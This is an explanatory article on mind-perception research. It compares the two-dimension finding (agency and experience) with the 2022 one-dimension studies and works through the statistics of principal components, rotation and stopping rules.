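# Do people judge minds on a single dimension? The evidence, and what it means for judgments of machines

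## What does it mean to say that people judge minds on one dimension?

Mind perception is the judgment that something has or lacks mental capacities. People make such judgments about one another and about dogs, foetuses, companies, gods and computers. Psychologists study these judgments partly because other decisions seem to follow from them. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) lists research that links the perception of mind to withdrawing life support from terminally ill patients, eating meat, and holding autonomous machines responsible for what they do.

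A mind can do many things, such as remember, make plans, get hungry, and feel embarrassed. When researchers ask people about each of these separately, the answers tend to rise and fall together. For example, people usually credit whatever they think has memory with fear as well. Psychologists disagree about how many underlying quantities are needed to describe these answers. Some think one is enough, a single scale from no mind (a rock) to full mind (an adult human). The better-known view has two, agency and experience. Other studies have found three, but Tzelios and colleagues point out that the three differ from study to study.

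### How psychologists measure it

In the usual study, participants rate how much each of several entities (people, animals, objects, institutions or machines) has each of several mental capacities, such as remembering or feeling pain. The scale often has seven points, from "not at all" to "very much". Researchers average the ratings across participants to make a table with a row for each entity and a column for each capacity. A dog's row, for example, has one average for hunger and another for self-control. The researchers then look at which columns resemble each other.

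Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) made the idea of two dimensions familiar with *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They showed website visitors pairs of characters, drawn from a set that included a baby, a frog, God and a robot, and asked which of the two had more of a given mental capacity. They found that the capacities fell into two groups, which they named experience and agency.

Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, control oneself and act. Its items in the survey included remembering things, "making plans and working toward goal", exercising self-restraint, and telling right from wrong. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, with items such as feeling hungry, feeling afraid, and physical or emotional pain and pleasure. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the full wording. Understanding how others feel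 was grouped with agency, and consciousness was narrowly grouped with experience. Respondents never saw "agency" and "experience" as headings, because Gray and her colleagues chose these labels after a statistical analysis of the responses had grouped the items.

Studies also differ in what they correlate. An entity-level analysis uses each entity's average ratings, after pooling over the people who gave them. Its question is whether the entities that score high on hunger also score high on planning. A rating-level analysis keeps the individual answers, so differences between people count as well. Where there is only one entity, those differences are all there is. For *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, for example, researchers had participants rate a robot called George on capacities from the 2007 survey. A correlation between fear and planning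 in those data means that the people who thought George more capable of fear also thought him more capable of making plans. It does not tell us how robots compare with dogs. (In the first of the experiments three groupings came out, and the researchers then reran the analysis with the number fixed at two.)

### One dimension as the older assumption

According to Gray and colleagues, researchers before 2007 generally assumed that "things simply have more or less mind". They mention Alan Turing, for whom a computer has a mind if a perceiver cannot tell it from a human, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom whether something has a mind depends on the perceiver. Dennett also described the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as though it had a mind, as people do with clocks and cars. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that this way of thinking suggests a yes-or-no verdict. Such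 a verdict is cruder than a scale, but neither can describe an entity that has much of one kind of mind and little of another.

It is hard to judge how widespread this assumption was, because the testimony comes mostly from the people who set out to replace it. Gray and colleagues complained that nobody had looked into the question, and they cite no earlier psychologist who had argued for a single dimension, so the assumption seems to have been more of a habit than a theory. Four years later, Wegner and other co-workers wrote that mind perception was "originally thought to proceed along a single dimension" (quoted in Bownds, 2011, *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology*).

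Gray and colleagues offered an explanation for the habit of judging minds on one dimension. They had also asked respondents which character they liked more, which they would save from destruction, which they would rather make happy, and which was more likely to have a soul. The answers to all four questions correlated with both agency and experience. On their account, people draw on both dimensions at once when they value minds, and the result looks like one scale.

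Researchers continued to treat mind as one quantity, running from low to high, after the survey. Tzelios and colleagues list nine works published between 2007 and 2019 that do so, including a 2019 study by Lee, Lee and Sah of how people perceive a mind in a chatbot. Four of the nine have Kurt Gray or Daniel Wegner as an author, so even the proponents of two dimensions sometimes found a single one useful. But adding all the ratings into one score does not test whether the score loses information, which requires looking at the correlations among the ratings.

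### Correlation and principal components

A correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rock's average ratings are 1 for planning and 1 for hunger, a dog's are 4 and 6, and an adult human's are 7 and 7. Then r is 0.93. It is high despite the gap between the dog's two ratings because a correlation depends on whether entities keep the same relative standing from one capacity to the other. People could rate every animal higher on feeling than on thinking, and the two sets of ratings could still correlate almost perfectly.

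With eighteen capacities there are 153 such correlations, too many to take in by eye. Principal component analysis replaces the many correlated ratings with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component uses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from entity to entity. Each later component also varies as much as possible, but must be uncorrelated with all the components before it.

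Researchers usually begin by rescaling the ratings of each capacity so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals 1. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. After the rescaling, a component with an eigenvalue of 5 captures as much variance as five capacities combined. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the number of capacities. A loading links a capacity to a component, and on the scaling that psychologists commonly use, it is the correlation between the two.

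The smallest case is worth working through, because the same arithmetic lies behind many of the percentages in this literature. Take just two scores for each entity, one for agency (A) and one for experience (E), each with variance 1 and with a positive correlation r between them. A component is a sum aA + bE. Its weights have to satisfy a² + b² = 1, since otherwise one could inflate the variance at will by picking bigger weights. The variance of the sum is

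a² + b² + 2abr = 1 + 2abr.

This variance is largest when a and b are equal, so the first component is the sum of agency and experience, with variance (eigenvalue) 1 + r. The second component is the difference between them, with eigenvalue 1 − r. The total variance is 2, so the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of it.

If the correlation r between agency and experience is 0.7, a single dimension explains 85% of the variance in the two scores. The minimum possible share is 50%, which occurs when agency and experience are uncorrelated (r = 0), so 85% is less overwhelming than it sounds. In the same data, agency scores account for r², or 49%, of the variance in experience scores and leave 51% unexplained.

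Jolliffe and Cadima's example of fossil teeth shows that a small second component can separate groups that the first does not. The data are nine measurements on each of 88 teeth from early mammals. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it measures an aspect of shape. The sample was suspected to contain more than one species, and the teeth separate along the shape component into a compact cluster, probably one species, and a looser group from some related animal.

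### Stopping and rotating

Principal component analysis yields as many components as there are capacities, or fewer if there are few entities, so researchers use a stopping rule to decide how many to keep. One popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should account for more variance than a single capacity does. Another keeps enough components to account for a set share of the variance; Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common but subjective cut-off.

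Both rules give odd results when there are only two scores. The eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the first rule keeps exactly one component at any positive correlation, even r = 0.05. The 70% rule keeps one as soon as r reaches 0.4. A correlation of 0.05 is far too weak to show that agency and experience are the same thing, so the first rule's count of one dimension is not good evidence that they are.

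Researchers who keep two or more components often rotate them, which means re-expressing them so that they are easier to interpret. Ideally, each capacity then loads heavily on one component and lightly on the rest. The most popular method is varimax. Together, the rotated components account for exactly as much variance as before, but Jolliffe and Cadima note that the variance is spread more evenly among them.

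In the two-score example, with r = 0.7, agency and experience both load 0.92 on the first component before rotation, and they load 0.39 and −0.39 on the second. The components' shares of variance are 85% and 15%. After a 45-degree rotation, agency loads 0.93 on one component and 0.38 on the other, and experience does the reverse. The shares are now 50% each, although the ratings are the same. Readers will think of one large dimension with a remainder if they see only the unrotated result, or of two equal dimensions if they see only the rotated one.

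### How factor analysis differs

"Component" and "factor" come from different methods, though psychologists often use the words interchangeably. Principal component analysis summarizes the ratings themselves, including their measurement error, and is designed to preserve their variance. Factor analysis starts from a model of where the ratings come from. The model assumes that each rating equals an unobserved variable, the factor, times a loading, plus a part specific to the capacity being rated. Researchers fit it to reproduce the correlations among the ratings, setting aside the specific parts.

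If a single factor accounts for all the correlations between ratings, the correlation between any two capacities must equal the product of their loadings on that factor. For example, if the loadings are 0.9 for fear, 0.8 for memory and 0.7 for planning, then fear and memory must correlate at 0.72, fear and planning at 0.63, and memory and planning at 0.56. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* compares such a set of correlations to a multiplication table. A factor on which all the rated capacities load is called a general factor.

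The choice of method can change the answer. In 2003, Preacher and MacCallum warned against the common practice of extracting principal components, keeping those with eigenvalues above 1, and applying varimax rotation. They showed that this combination, which Gray and colleagues used, can seriously affect what a study seems to find.

### Three things that "one dimension" can mean

The sentence "people judge minds on one dimension" can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that ratings of different capacities correlate highly. A stronger claim is that one factor is enough to reproduce those correlations. The strongest claim is that people have a single concept of having more or less mind, and use it whatever capacity a researcher asks about.

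High correlations do not guarantee that one factor is enough. Two scores cannot test this, because a single factor with loadings of √r reproduces any positive correlation r exactly. A test needs more capacities. Suppose there are six, three about thinking and three about feeling. If every pair correlates at 0.7, one factor accounts for all the correlations. If pairs within the same group correlate at 0.9 and pairs from different groups at 0.7, a single factor can't reproduce the pattern, even though no correlation is lower than before.

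| | Every pair at 0.7 | 0.9 within groups, 0.7 between |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Share of the first component | 75% | 82% |
| Next eigenvalue | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of the next component | 5% | 12% |
| Factors needed to reproduce the correlations | 1 | 2 |

One factor reproduces the correlations in the left-hand column exactly, with a loading of 0.84 for each capacity. The closest it can come to those in the right-hand column is a correlation of 0.78 for every pair, which is too low within the groups and too high between them. Yet the right-hand column has the larger first component. Neither column has a second eigenvalue above 1, so the popular rule of counting eigenvalues above 1 would give one dimension in both cases. The share of variance in the first component, the number authors quote most readily, therefore doesn't show whether one factor is enough.

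(Strictly, a one-factor pattern can also hold among weak correlations, with loadings of 0.3, say. In the debate over mind perception the high correlations are common ground, and the one-factor claim comes on top of them.)

Ratings can fit a single factor well even when people are using more than one concept. If people rated each month of the year for warmth and day length, the two sets of ratings would correlate strongly because warmer months tend to have longer days, not because people confuse warmth with daylight. The same might be true of minds. Someone could have separate ideas of thinking and feeling, apply both carefully, and still produce ratings that fit one factor, because the rocks and chairs on the list can do neither and the adult humans can do both. A general tendency to give higher ratings to things one likes would have a similar effect.

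Authors often shift from one meaning to another without saying so. Tzelios and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 80% or more of the variance in each of their four studies, and that most of their stopping rules kept only that component. These results concern correlations among average ratings, but they conclude from them that a single dimension best captures how individuals conceptualize mind, which is a claim about concepts. Later they more carefully describe their methods as "statistical models, not mechanistic models of the underlying phenomena". That caution about what such methods can show seems right to me, whether or not their conclusion is correct.

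The correlations cannot provide evidence that people have a single concept of mind, but an experiment could. It would change only what people believe about an entity's feelings, then test whether they also revise their view of how well it can plan. Such a revision would be spillover, which is a change in perceived agency caused by information about experience, or the reverse. People with one concept of mind should show considerable spillover, while people with two separate concepts need not change their view of the entity's planning.

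## What did the studies that found one dimension do?

The main evidence for one dimension comes from four studies that Kallie Tzelios, Lisa Williams, John Omerod and Eliza Bliss-Moreau published together in 2022. The researchers collected ratings and estimated how many components were needed to describe the ratings. They did not try to change what anyone believed about an entity, so none of the four studies was a spillover experiment.

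Tzelios and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because their methods differed. The 2007 survey used 13 entities, eight of them human, and several later studies used ten or fewer. In some studies, each participant rated only one entity, or rated several entities on only one capacity. In others, participants saw two entities at a time, so the comparison may have shaped their answers. Tzelios and colleagues therefore drew up a longer list of entities and asked every participant to rate all of them on all the capacities.

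### Participants, entities and capacities

| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 39 | 38 | 156 |
| Entities | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Capacities | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ratings per student | 360 | 240 | 240 | 258 |
| Question format | by entity | by entity | by capacity | by capacity |
| Share of the first component | 84.78% | 83.29% | 82.20% | 79.69% |

The participants were psychology undergraduates who came to a laboratory for course credit. Most were women aged 19 or 20, and most were White or North East Asian. The time available for collecting data determined the sample sizes, and the researchers excluded no one's answers.

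Of the 40 entities, fourteen were human, from a fertilized egg and a six-month foetus to a teenager and an elderly person, and they included a dead person, a murderer and "you". Twelve were animals, from a cockroach to a chimpanzee. The other fourteen were a chair, a rock, a tree, bacteria, a virus, a hurricane, nature, God or "a higher power", Google, Siri (Apple's voice assistant), a university, a court of law, the International Red Cross and the United Nations. Study 3 added an immigrant, an identity thief and a robber, because people sometimes dehumanize them. Students saw each entity as a label with a line drawing, and were told to rate the whole category and treat the drawing as one example of it.

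Students gave their ratings on the usual seven-point scale. All four studies asked about remembering, exercising self-control, acting morally and feeling hunger. Studies 1, 2a and 2b also asked about pain and desire, and Study 1 added sensing the environment, perceiving the surroundings and being aware of the passage of time. Study 3 asked about fear and pleasure instead of pain and desire, so its six capacities were the same ones that Kurt Gray, Jenkins, Heberlein and Wegner used in their 2011 research on psychopathology. Each set of six contains three agency capacities and three experience capacities, so the ratings could have separated the two.

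Tzelios and colleagues deliberately left fear and pleasure out until Study 3. They regard attributing emotions as only one part of mind perception, and they count fear and pleasure as emotions but not pain, desire or hunger. They could therefore see whether the number of dimensions changed when emotions were added after three studies without them. It stayed at one. The first component's share was 79.69%, a little below the 82.20% in Study 2b, which used the same question format. The drop could come from the emotions, the three new entities or the new students, since all of them changed at once.

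### The two question formats

In Studies 1 and 2a (the by-entity format), students rated one entity on every capacity before going on to the next entity, and the computer randomized the order of the entities for each student. In Studies 2b and 3 (the by-capacity format), students rated every entity on one capacity before going on to the next capacity, and the computer randomized the order of the capacities for each student.

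The by-entity format could produce a single dimension by itself. Someone who answers six questions about a dog in a row may base all six answers on an overall impression of the dog, which would make the capacities correlate more strongly than they should. Someone who rates 40 entities for hunger in a row has less reason to make the dog's hunger match its self-control, which may not come up until a hundred ratings later.

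Studies 2a and 2b tested this by randomly assigning students to one format or the other, with the same entities and capacities in both. The first component accounted for 83.29% of the variance in the by-entity format and 82.20% in the by-capacity format. If repeated impressions were the main source of the single dimension, the difference should have been much larger. The comparison can't rule out that students applied an existing overall impression, such as how much they like dogs, in either format.

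### From ratings to a number of dimensions

Tzelios and colleagues first averaged each entity's ratings across all the students in a study. In Study 1, this reduced 13,320 ratings to a table with 40 rows and nine columns. The averaging made this an entity-level analysis and removed disagreements between students before the researchers looked for dimensions.

They then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The shares in the table above are easier to judge against the smallest share that a first component could have, which is one divided by the number of capacities: 11% with nine capacities and 17% with six. One can also ask what correlations would produce such shares. If k capacities all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

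(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of the six capacities were equally correlated, a share of 83.29% would correspond to a correlation of 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.83 for Study 1, 0.79 for Study 2b and 0.76 for Study 3. The real correlations must vary around these figures, but they are high. Entities with high average ratings for hunger also tended to have high average ratings for self-control.

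The researchers used nine stopping rules from a package for the statistical language R to decide how many components to keep. They had started with 13 rules and dropped four after a simulation study found that they perform poorly. That is a sensible reason, but the researchers do not report the results of those four rules, so readers cannot check whether dropping them made a difference.

One of the nine rules, rnd-Lambda, shuffles the numbers within each column of the table, so a dog might get a rock's number for hunger and a court's number for memory. Any correlation that remains between capacities is due to chance. The rule repeats the shuffle many times, runs a principal component analysis each time, and keeps a component of the real data only if it is larger than chance would produce.

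The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the length of the corresponding piece of a stick broken at random. If a stick breaks into six pieces, the longest averages 41% of its length and the second longest 24%. With six capacities, the first component therefore has to explain more than 41% of the variance and the second more than 24%. When the first explains 80%, the second can't meet that threshold because only 20% of the variance is left.

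The other seven rules use a method that Auer and Gervini published in 2008. It estimates the number of dimensions while applying a penalty for each one. As the penalty rises, the estimate falls in steps, say from four to two and then to one. If an estimate stays the same over a long range of penalties, it probably reflects something real in the data. Each of the seven rules picks the highest number of dimensions that holds over a long enough range, and they differ only in how long that range must be. The nine rules are therefore not nine independent checks, since seven of them rely on the same series of estimates.

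Finally, Tzelios and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether the count depended on which students happened to take part. For Study 1, they drew 37 students at random from the original 37, putting each student back after the draw, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. A typical sample contains about 24 different students. They then averaged the ratings again, repeated the principal component analysis and applied the nine rules. They did this 500 times for each study.

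### What the stopping rules gave

The next table has the number of bootstrap samples, out of 500, in which each rule gave one dimension.

| Stopping rule | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rnd-Lambda, broken stick, twice mean, t-test 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| K-means 1, K-means 3, change point | 500 | 500 | 491 | 500 |
| Spectral | 500 | 500 | 342 | 500 |
| t-test | 1 | 191 | 498 | 464 |

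The exception is the t-test rule, one of the seven based on Auer and Gervini's method. In Study 1 it gave two dimensions in 326 samples, three in 147, and four to six in 26. In Study 2a it gave two dimensions in 216 samples and three in 93. Tzelios and colleagues mark two as the majority answer for Study 2a, but it was only the most common answer, at 216 of 500 samples. They take the result from the other eight rules as the consensus.

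They are probably right not to make much of the exception. The t-test rule found one dimension in 191 samples in Study 2a and 498 in Study 2b, although the two studies differ only in question format and their first components are almost the same size. The spectral rule's count fell from 500 to 342, so the two rules give opposite results on which format yields more dimensions. Rules whose results change this much on such similar data look unreliable.

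The bootstrap's long row of 500s supports a narrower claim than it seems to, because only the students varied from one sample to the next. The 40 or 43 entities and the six or nine capacities stayed the same, so the bootstrap cannot show what would happen with a different list of either. The data depended on which entities and capacities were chosen, although Tzelios and colleagues write that their approach let the data "speak for themselves".

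### Where each entity falls

To place the entities on the single dimension, the researchers ran a separate factor analysis on the individual ratings, without averaging them first. This gave a score for each entity from each student, and they then averaged each entity's scores across the students. For Study 3, Tzelios and colleagues give the following order, from least mind to most.

| Rank | Entities, lowest first |
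|---|---|
| 1–9 | chair, rock, dead person, cyclone or hurricane, fertilized human egg, Siri, virus, bacteria, Google |
| 10–18 | tree, nature, brain-dead person, six-month foetus, university, court of law, International Red Cross, God or a higher power, United Nations |
| 19–27 | cockroach, fish, sparrow, mouse, person with dementia, rabbit, whale, person with drug addiction, murderer |
| 28–36 | human infant, elephant, cat, identity thief, gorilla, robber, dolphin, chimpanzee, dog |
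| 37–43 | elderly person, human child, blind person, immigrant, teenager, you, human adult |

All the non-animals are in the bottom 18, together with the dead person, the brain-dead person, the fertilized egg and the foetus. Every animal ranks above them, even the cockroach. Counting from the bottom, Siri is sixth, below a virus, and Google is ninth. The foetus is 13th, between a brain-dead person and a university, and God is 17th, between the Red Cross and the United Nations.

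The murderer ranks below an infant, and the robber ranks between a gorilla and a dolphin, perhaps because two of the six capacities the students rated were acting morally and exercising self-control. A student could rate a murderer low on both without thinking that murderers feel less hunger or fear than other adults. The immigrant, whom the researchers had also added as a possible target of dehumanization, ranks fourth from the top.

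A middle rank is hard to interpret because different sets of ratings can produce it. Suppose one entity gets 5 for each of the three agency capacities and 1 for each of the three experience capacities, and another gets the reverse. If all six capacities count equally, they get the same score. The United Nations and a fish are two ranks apart. Students may well have credited the United Nations with memory and the fish with hunger, but we can't tell from the order alone. The bottom and top ranks are easier to interpret, because an entity gets there only if nearly all its ratings are low or nearly all are high.

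### A second factor that resembled agency and experience

*Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract by Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau, reports one analysis that is not in the main text of the 2022 article. The abstract describes three studies with 270 participants in total. The 2022 samples add up to the same number, so these are almost certainly the same students, with Studies 2a and 2b counted as one. The analyses differ slightly from the published ones, since the abstract gives 40 entities throughout and puts the variance explained by the single dimension at 82–84%.

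The researchers then forced the analysis to produce two factors. The result "roughly mapped onto two dimensions (agency and experience)", as in earlier research, but they called the fit unsatisfactory because the second factor had an eigenvalue below 1.

That reason is weak, because the invented ratings for six capacities in the previous section needed two factors even though their second eigenvalue was only 0.7 and their first component explained 82% of the variance. That percentage is within the range that Tzelios and colleagues report.

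The resemblance to agency and experience is also some evidence that the leftover variance was more than noise. There are 31 ways to divide six capacities into two groups, and noise would have no particular tendency to produce the division that other researchers had already found. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the resemblance was, but the abstract says only "roughly" and gives no loadings. Still, the most natural reading is that the students' ratings contained a large common dimension and a small difference between thinking and feeling. Whether that difference counts as a second dimension depends on what the dimensions will be used for.

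### The limits of the studies

Tzelios and colleagues asked about so many entities that they had room for only 11 capacities across the four studies. They discuss this limitation at more length than any other, and accept that a longer list might change the result. They point to Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), who asked about 40 capacities for between two and 21 entities in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life* and found three dimensions, which they named body (hunger and pain, for example), heart (emotions) and mind (remembering and reasoning). Later research by Weisman and others, with 23 capacities, found the same three dimensions in the United States but less clearly in other countries. In 2021, Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao asked about 40 capacities for 36 animals and found two dimensions, one emotive and one cognitive.

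The list of 11 capacities omits planning, thinking and communicating, which are central to agency as the 2007 survey measured it, and these omissions matter as much as the list's length. Only remembering, self-control and morality represent agency, and the last two concern good behaviour. People might think of Siri or Google as able to plan or communicate but lacking a conscience, and such an entity had little opportunity to score high on agency and low on experience. Tzelios and colleagues propose combining the longer lists of capacities with their own list of entities, and spreading the ratings over several sessions so that participants do not tire.

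They also concede that their students came from a narrow part of the world's population, and that people elsewhere may judge minds differently. This seems a serious limitation for a claim about how people in general see minds, because the three dimensions found in the United States did not replicate well in other countries.

They also concede that their methods are linear, so they look for straight-line relations between capacities. This limitation may favour their conclusion. People could place every entity on one scale of mind even if ratings of hunger rise steeply near the bottom and then level off, while ratings of morality stay low until near the top. A graph of morality against hunger would then be a curve. A linear method cannot capture a curve with one component, so it may report a second even though both ratings depend on a single scale.

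The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of measures for research on human–robot interaction hosted at George Mason University, lists the measure as meeting eight of 13 guidelines, or 62%, in its entry *Unidimensional Mind Perception*. The unmet guidelines include reporting reliability (how consistent the ratings are) and having at least ten participants per item. Study 1 had about four students per capacity and Studies 2a and 2b had between six and seven, but Study 3 had 26 and produced the same result. Arguably, the sample should be counted in entities rather than students anyway, because each row of the table is an entity after averaging. Each study had only 40 to 43 entities.

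### Replications and related studies since 2022

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the four studies or a reanalysis of their data. The data and code have been public from the start, so a reanalysis would not require new participants. Two 2025 papers cite the result without testing it again. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey of AI researchers and the public, cites it as evidence that there may be fewer than two dimensions, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* lists one, two and three dimensions as findings from different studies.

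Studies with other designs have mostly continued to find more than one dimension. In *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, McMurtrie (2023) gave 181 people a scale of mental capacities and analysed their answers with a form of factor analysis. He also used several criteria to decide how many factors to keep, and arrived at two, in line with the 2007 survey. So using several criteria does not by itself lead to a single dimension.

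In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants rated 18 capacities after playing a game. The researchers found an experience factor with an eigenvalue of 9.59 and an agency factor with an eigenvalue of 2.12. The agency factor was well above the cut-off of 1, which the forced second factor in the students' ratings did not reach. However, the study used three times as many capacities as Studies 2a, 2b and 3, and five of its seven agency capacities, including planning, thought and communication, were not in any of the four student studies.

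The most relevant recent work is *A question of perspective* (Bögemann, Harris and Nestler, 2025), which was designed to explain why some researchers find two dimensions and others three, rather than to test for one. In two online samples, of 157 and 150 people, Bögemann and colleagues separated differences between the entities from differences between the people rating them. The differences between people gave three dimensions, similar to body, heart and mind, while the differences between entities gave two, similar to agency and experience. They therefore found a second dimension in the same kind of differences that Tzelios and colleagues had studied by averaging over their students.

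## Why did the 2007 survey find two dimensions and the 2022 studies one?

The 2007 survey and the 2022 studies reached different conclusions from similar results. Both teams averaged their ratings by entity and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The first component accounted for 88% of the variance in 2007 and 80% to 85% in 2022, so by that measure the 2007 survey is slightly stronger evidence for a single dimension. The teams disagreed about the second component, which Gray and colleagues kept and Tzelios and colleagues did not.

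### What the 2007 eigenvalues describe

For each survey in 2007, a person compared all 78 pairs of the 13 characters on a single capacity, such as fear. A character's fear score was its average over its 12 comparisons and over everyone who took the fear survey. People completed 2,399 surveys on 24 topics (the 18 capacities and six personal judgments), or about 100 per topic. The analysis started from the table of average scores for the 13 characters on the 18 capacities.

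Two components had eigenvalues above 1, the first 15.85 and the second 1.46, out of a total of 18. Gray and colleagues assign the larger eigenvalue to Experience, which they say accounted for 88% of the variance, and the smaller to Agency, with 8%. Taken literally, this would make experience eleven times as important as agency in how people judge minds.

The rotated loadings show that this can't be right. Gray and colleagues published them in their supporting material, and Malle (2019) reprinted them in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* The variance a rotated factor accounts for is the sum of its squared loadings. That sum is 8.73 for Experience and 8.57 for Agency, or about 48% of the variance each. The total, 17.3, is the same as for the two published eigenvalues, but it is split almost evenly between the factors.

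One can also recover the eigenvalues before rotation from the rotated loadings. Multiplying each capacity's two loadings together and adding up the 18 products gives 7.18. In a two-by-two table, the factors' sums of squared loadings, 8.73 and 8.57, go on the diagonal, and 7.18 goes in the other two cells. Rotation changes the table's entries but not its eigenvalues, which are 15.83 and 1.46 and match the published figures to within rounding. The 88% and 8% therefore describe the components before rotation, not the rotated factors named Experience and Agency.

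The same calculation recovers the loadings before rotation. The next table gives them for nine of the 18 capacities.

| Capacity | Experience (rotated) | Agency (rotated) | First component (unrotated) | Second component (unrotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
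| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.42 |
| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | −0.56 |

The component that explains 88% of the variance is a general dimension running from little mind to much mind, like the one in the 2022 studies. All 18 capacities load about 0.8 or more on it, and self-control loads as highly as hunger, so it has little to do with experience in particular. The second component contrasts hunger, fear and pain with self-control, morality and memory. Eight of the capacities, including consciousness and thought, barely load on it.

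### What rotation added

Varimax rotation keeps the factors at right angles, so the characters' scores on Experience and Agency would correlate at exactly zero whatever the respondents had answered. The zero is therefore not evidence that people judge feeling and thinking independently.

A simpler method is to average each character's scores on the 11 Experience capacities, average its scores on the seven Agency capacities, and correlate the two averages. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.89, so on a graph of the two averages, most characters would lie near a diagonal line from low on both to high on both.

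The characters spread out much more widely in the graph that Gray and colleagues published because it shows factor scores, which are computed by rescaling both components to the same variance. Before the rescaling, the characters differ 3.3 times as much on the general component as on the contrast between feeling and self-control (the square root of 15.85/1.46). The graph is useful for seeing which characters are unusual for their overall level of mind, but it doesn't show how small those departures are compared with the differences in level.

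Oblique rotations allow factors to correlate. Malle used both oblique and orthogonal rotations in his own studies of mind perception. The first study found three factors, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.42 under oblique rotation. He also noticed that many of the capacities in the 2007 survey don't clearly belong to either Experience or Agency. Consciousness, for example, is placed under Experience because it loads 0.71 on that factor and 0.69 on Agency. Personality, pride and embarrassment also load similarly on both factors, and Malle notes that two later replications found the same capacities between the two.

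Rotation did not create the second dimension, though. Researchers choose the number of components before they rotate, and the second component describes a real difference in the ratings. Judging from the loadings, ratings of hunger and fear correlated at about 0.95 across the 13 characters, but ratings of hunger and self-control correlated at only about 0.32. A character's hunger rating was therefore a poor predictor of its self-control rating, even though one component explained 88% of the variance.

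### The eigenvalue rule and the number of capacities

Gray and colleagues kept the second component because its eigenvalue was above 1. Since the eigenvalues add up to the number of capacities, a component meets this cut-off if its share of the variance is more than one divided by that number. The cut-off is therefore 5.6% of the variance with 18 capacities and 16.7% with six. A component with 8% of the variance, like the second one in 2007, would be kept with 18 capacities but not with six.

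An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that agency capacities correlate at 0.95 with one another, that experience capacities do too, and that any agency capacity correlates at 0.78 with any experience capacity. With k capacities of each kind, the first two eigenvalues are

1 + 0.95(k − 1) + 0.78k and 1 + 0.95(k − 1) − 0.78k.

The expression for the second simplifies to 0.05 + 0.17k, so it grows steadily as the researcher adds capacities.

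| Capacities of each kind | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Second component's share | Dimensions by the eigenvalue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.24 | 0.56 | 9.3% | 1 |
| 5 | 8.70 | 0.90 | 9.0% | 1 |
| 6 | 10.43 | 1.07 | 8.9% | 2 |
| 9 | 15.62 | 1.58 | 8.8% | 2 |

The bottom row resembles the 2007 results, and the top row has as many capacities as three of the 2022 studies. The four rows differ only in the length of the questionnaire. People judge minds the same way in all of them, and the second component's share of the variance hardly changes, but somewhere between ten and twelve capacities the rule's result changes from one dimension to two. Even in the top row, the second component's eigenvalue is about ten times that of each of the four components after it (0.05), so it is not noise.

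In Study 2a, one of the 2022 studies, the rule could hardly have produced two dimensions. The first component accounted for 83.29% of the variance, leaving 16.71% for the other five. The second would have needed 16.67% to count as a dimension, nearly all of the remainder.

Malle, by contrast, applied the eigenvalue rule to long lists of capacities. He combined it with the scree test, in which the researcher plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where they level off. Together, the two methods indicated four dimensions for 28 capacities, five for 54, and anywhere from six to 13 for 60. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of randomized data, indicated three, three, and three or four, respectively. The studies differed in other ways too, but Malle regards the eigenvalue rule as known to extract too many components from long lists.

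Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) write in *Risky Business* that methodologists almost unanimously reject this rule, partly because it depends on the number of items. They add that social scientists still use it more than any other, partly because it is the default in popular software.

### What the broken-stick rule can and cannot return

The broken-stick rule, one of the nine that Tzelios and colleagues used, comes from ecology. Cangelosi and Goriely (2007), in *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, trace it to Robert MacArthur's work on bird communities, where the stick stood for a resource that species divide among themselves. Serge Frontier later proposed treating the total variance as the resource and the components as the species. If a stick breaks at random into p pieces, the kth longest piece has an expected length of

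(1/p) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/p).

With 18 capacities, this formula gives 19.4% of the variance for the first component and 13.9% for the second. In the 2007 survey, the first component explained 88.1% and the second 8.1%, so the rule keeps only the first. If Gray and her co-authors had used it, they would have reported a single dimension of mind perception.

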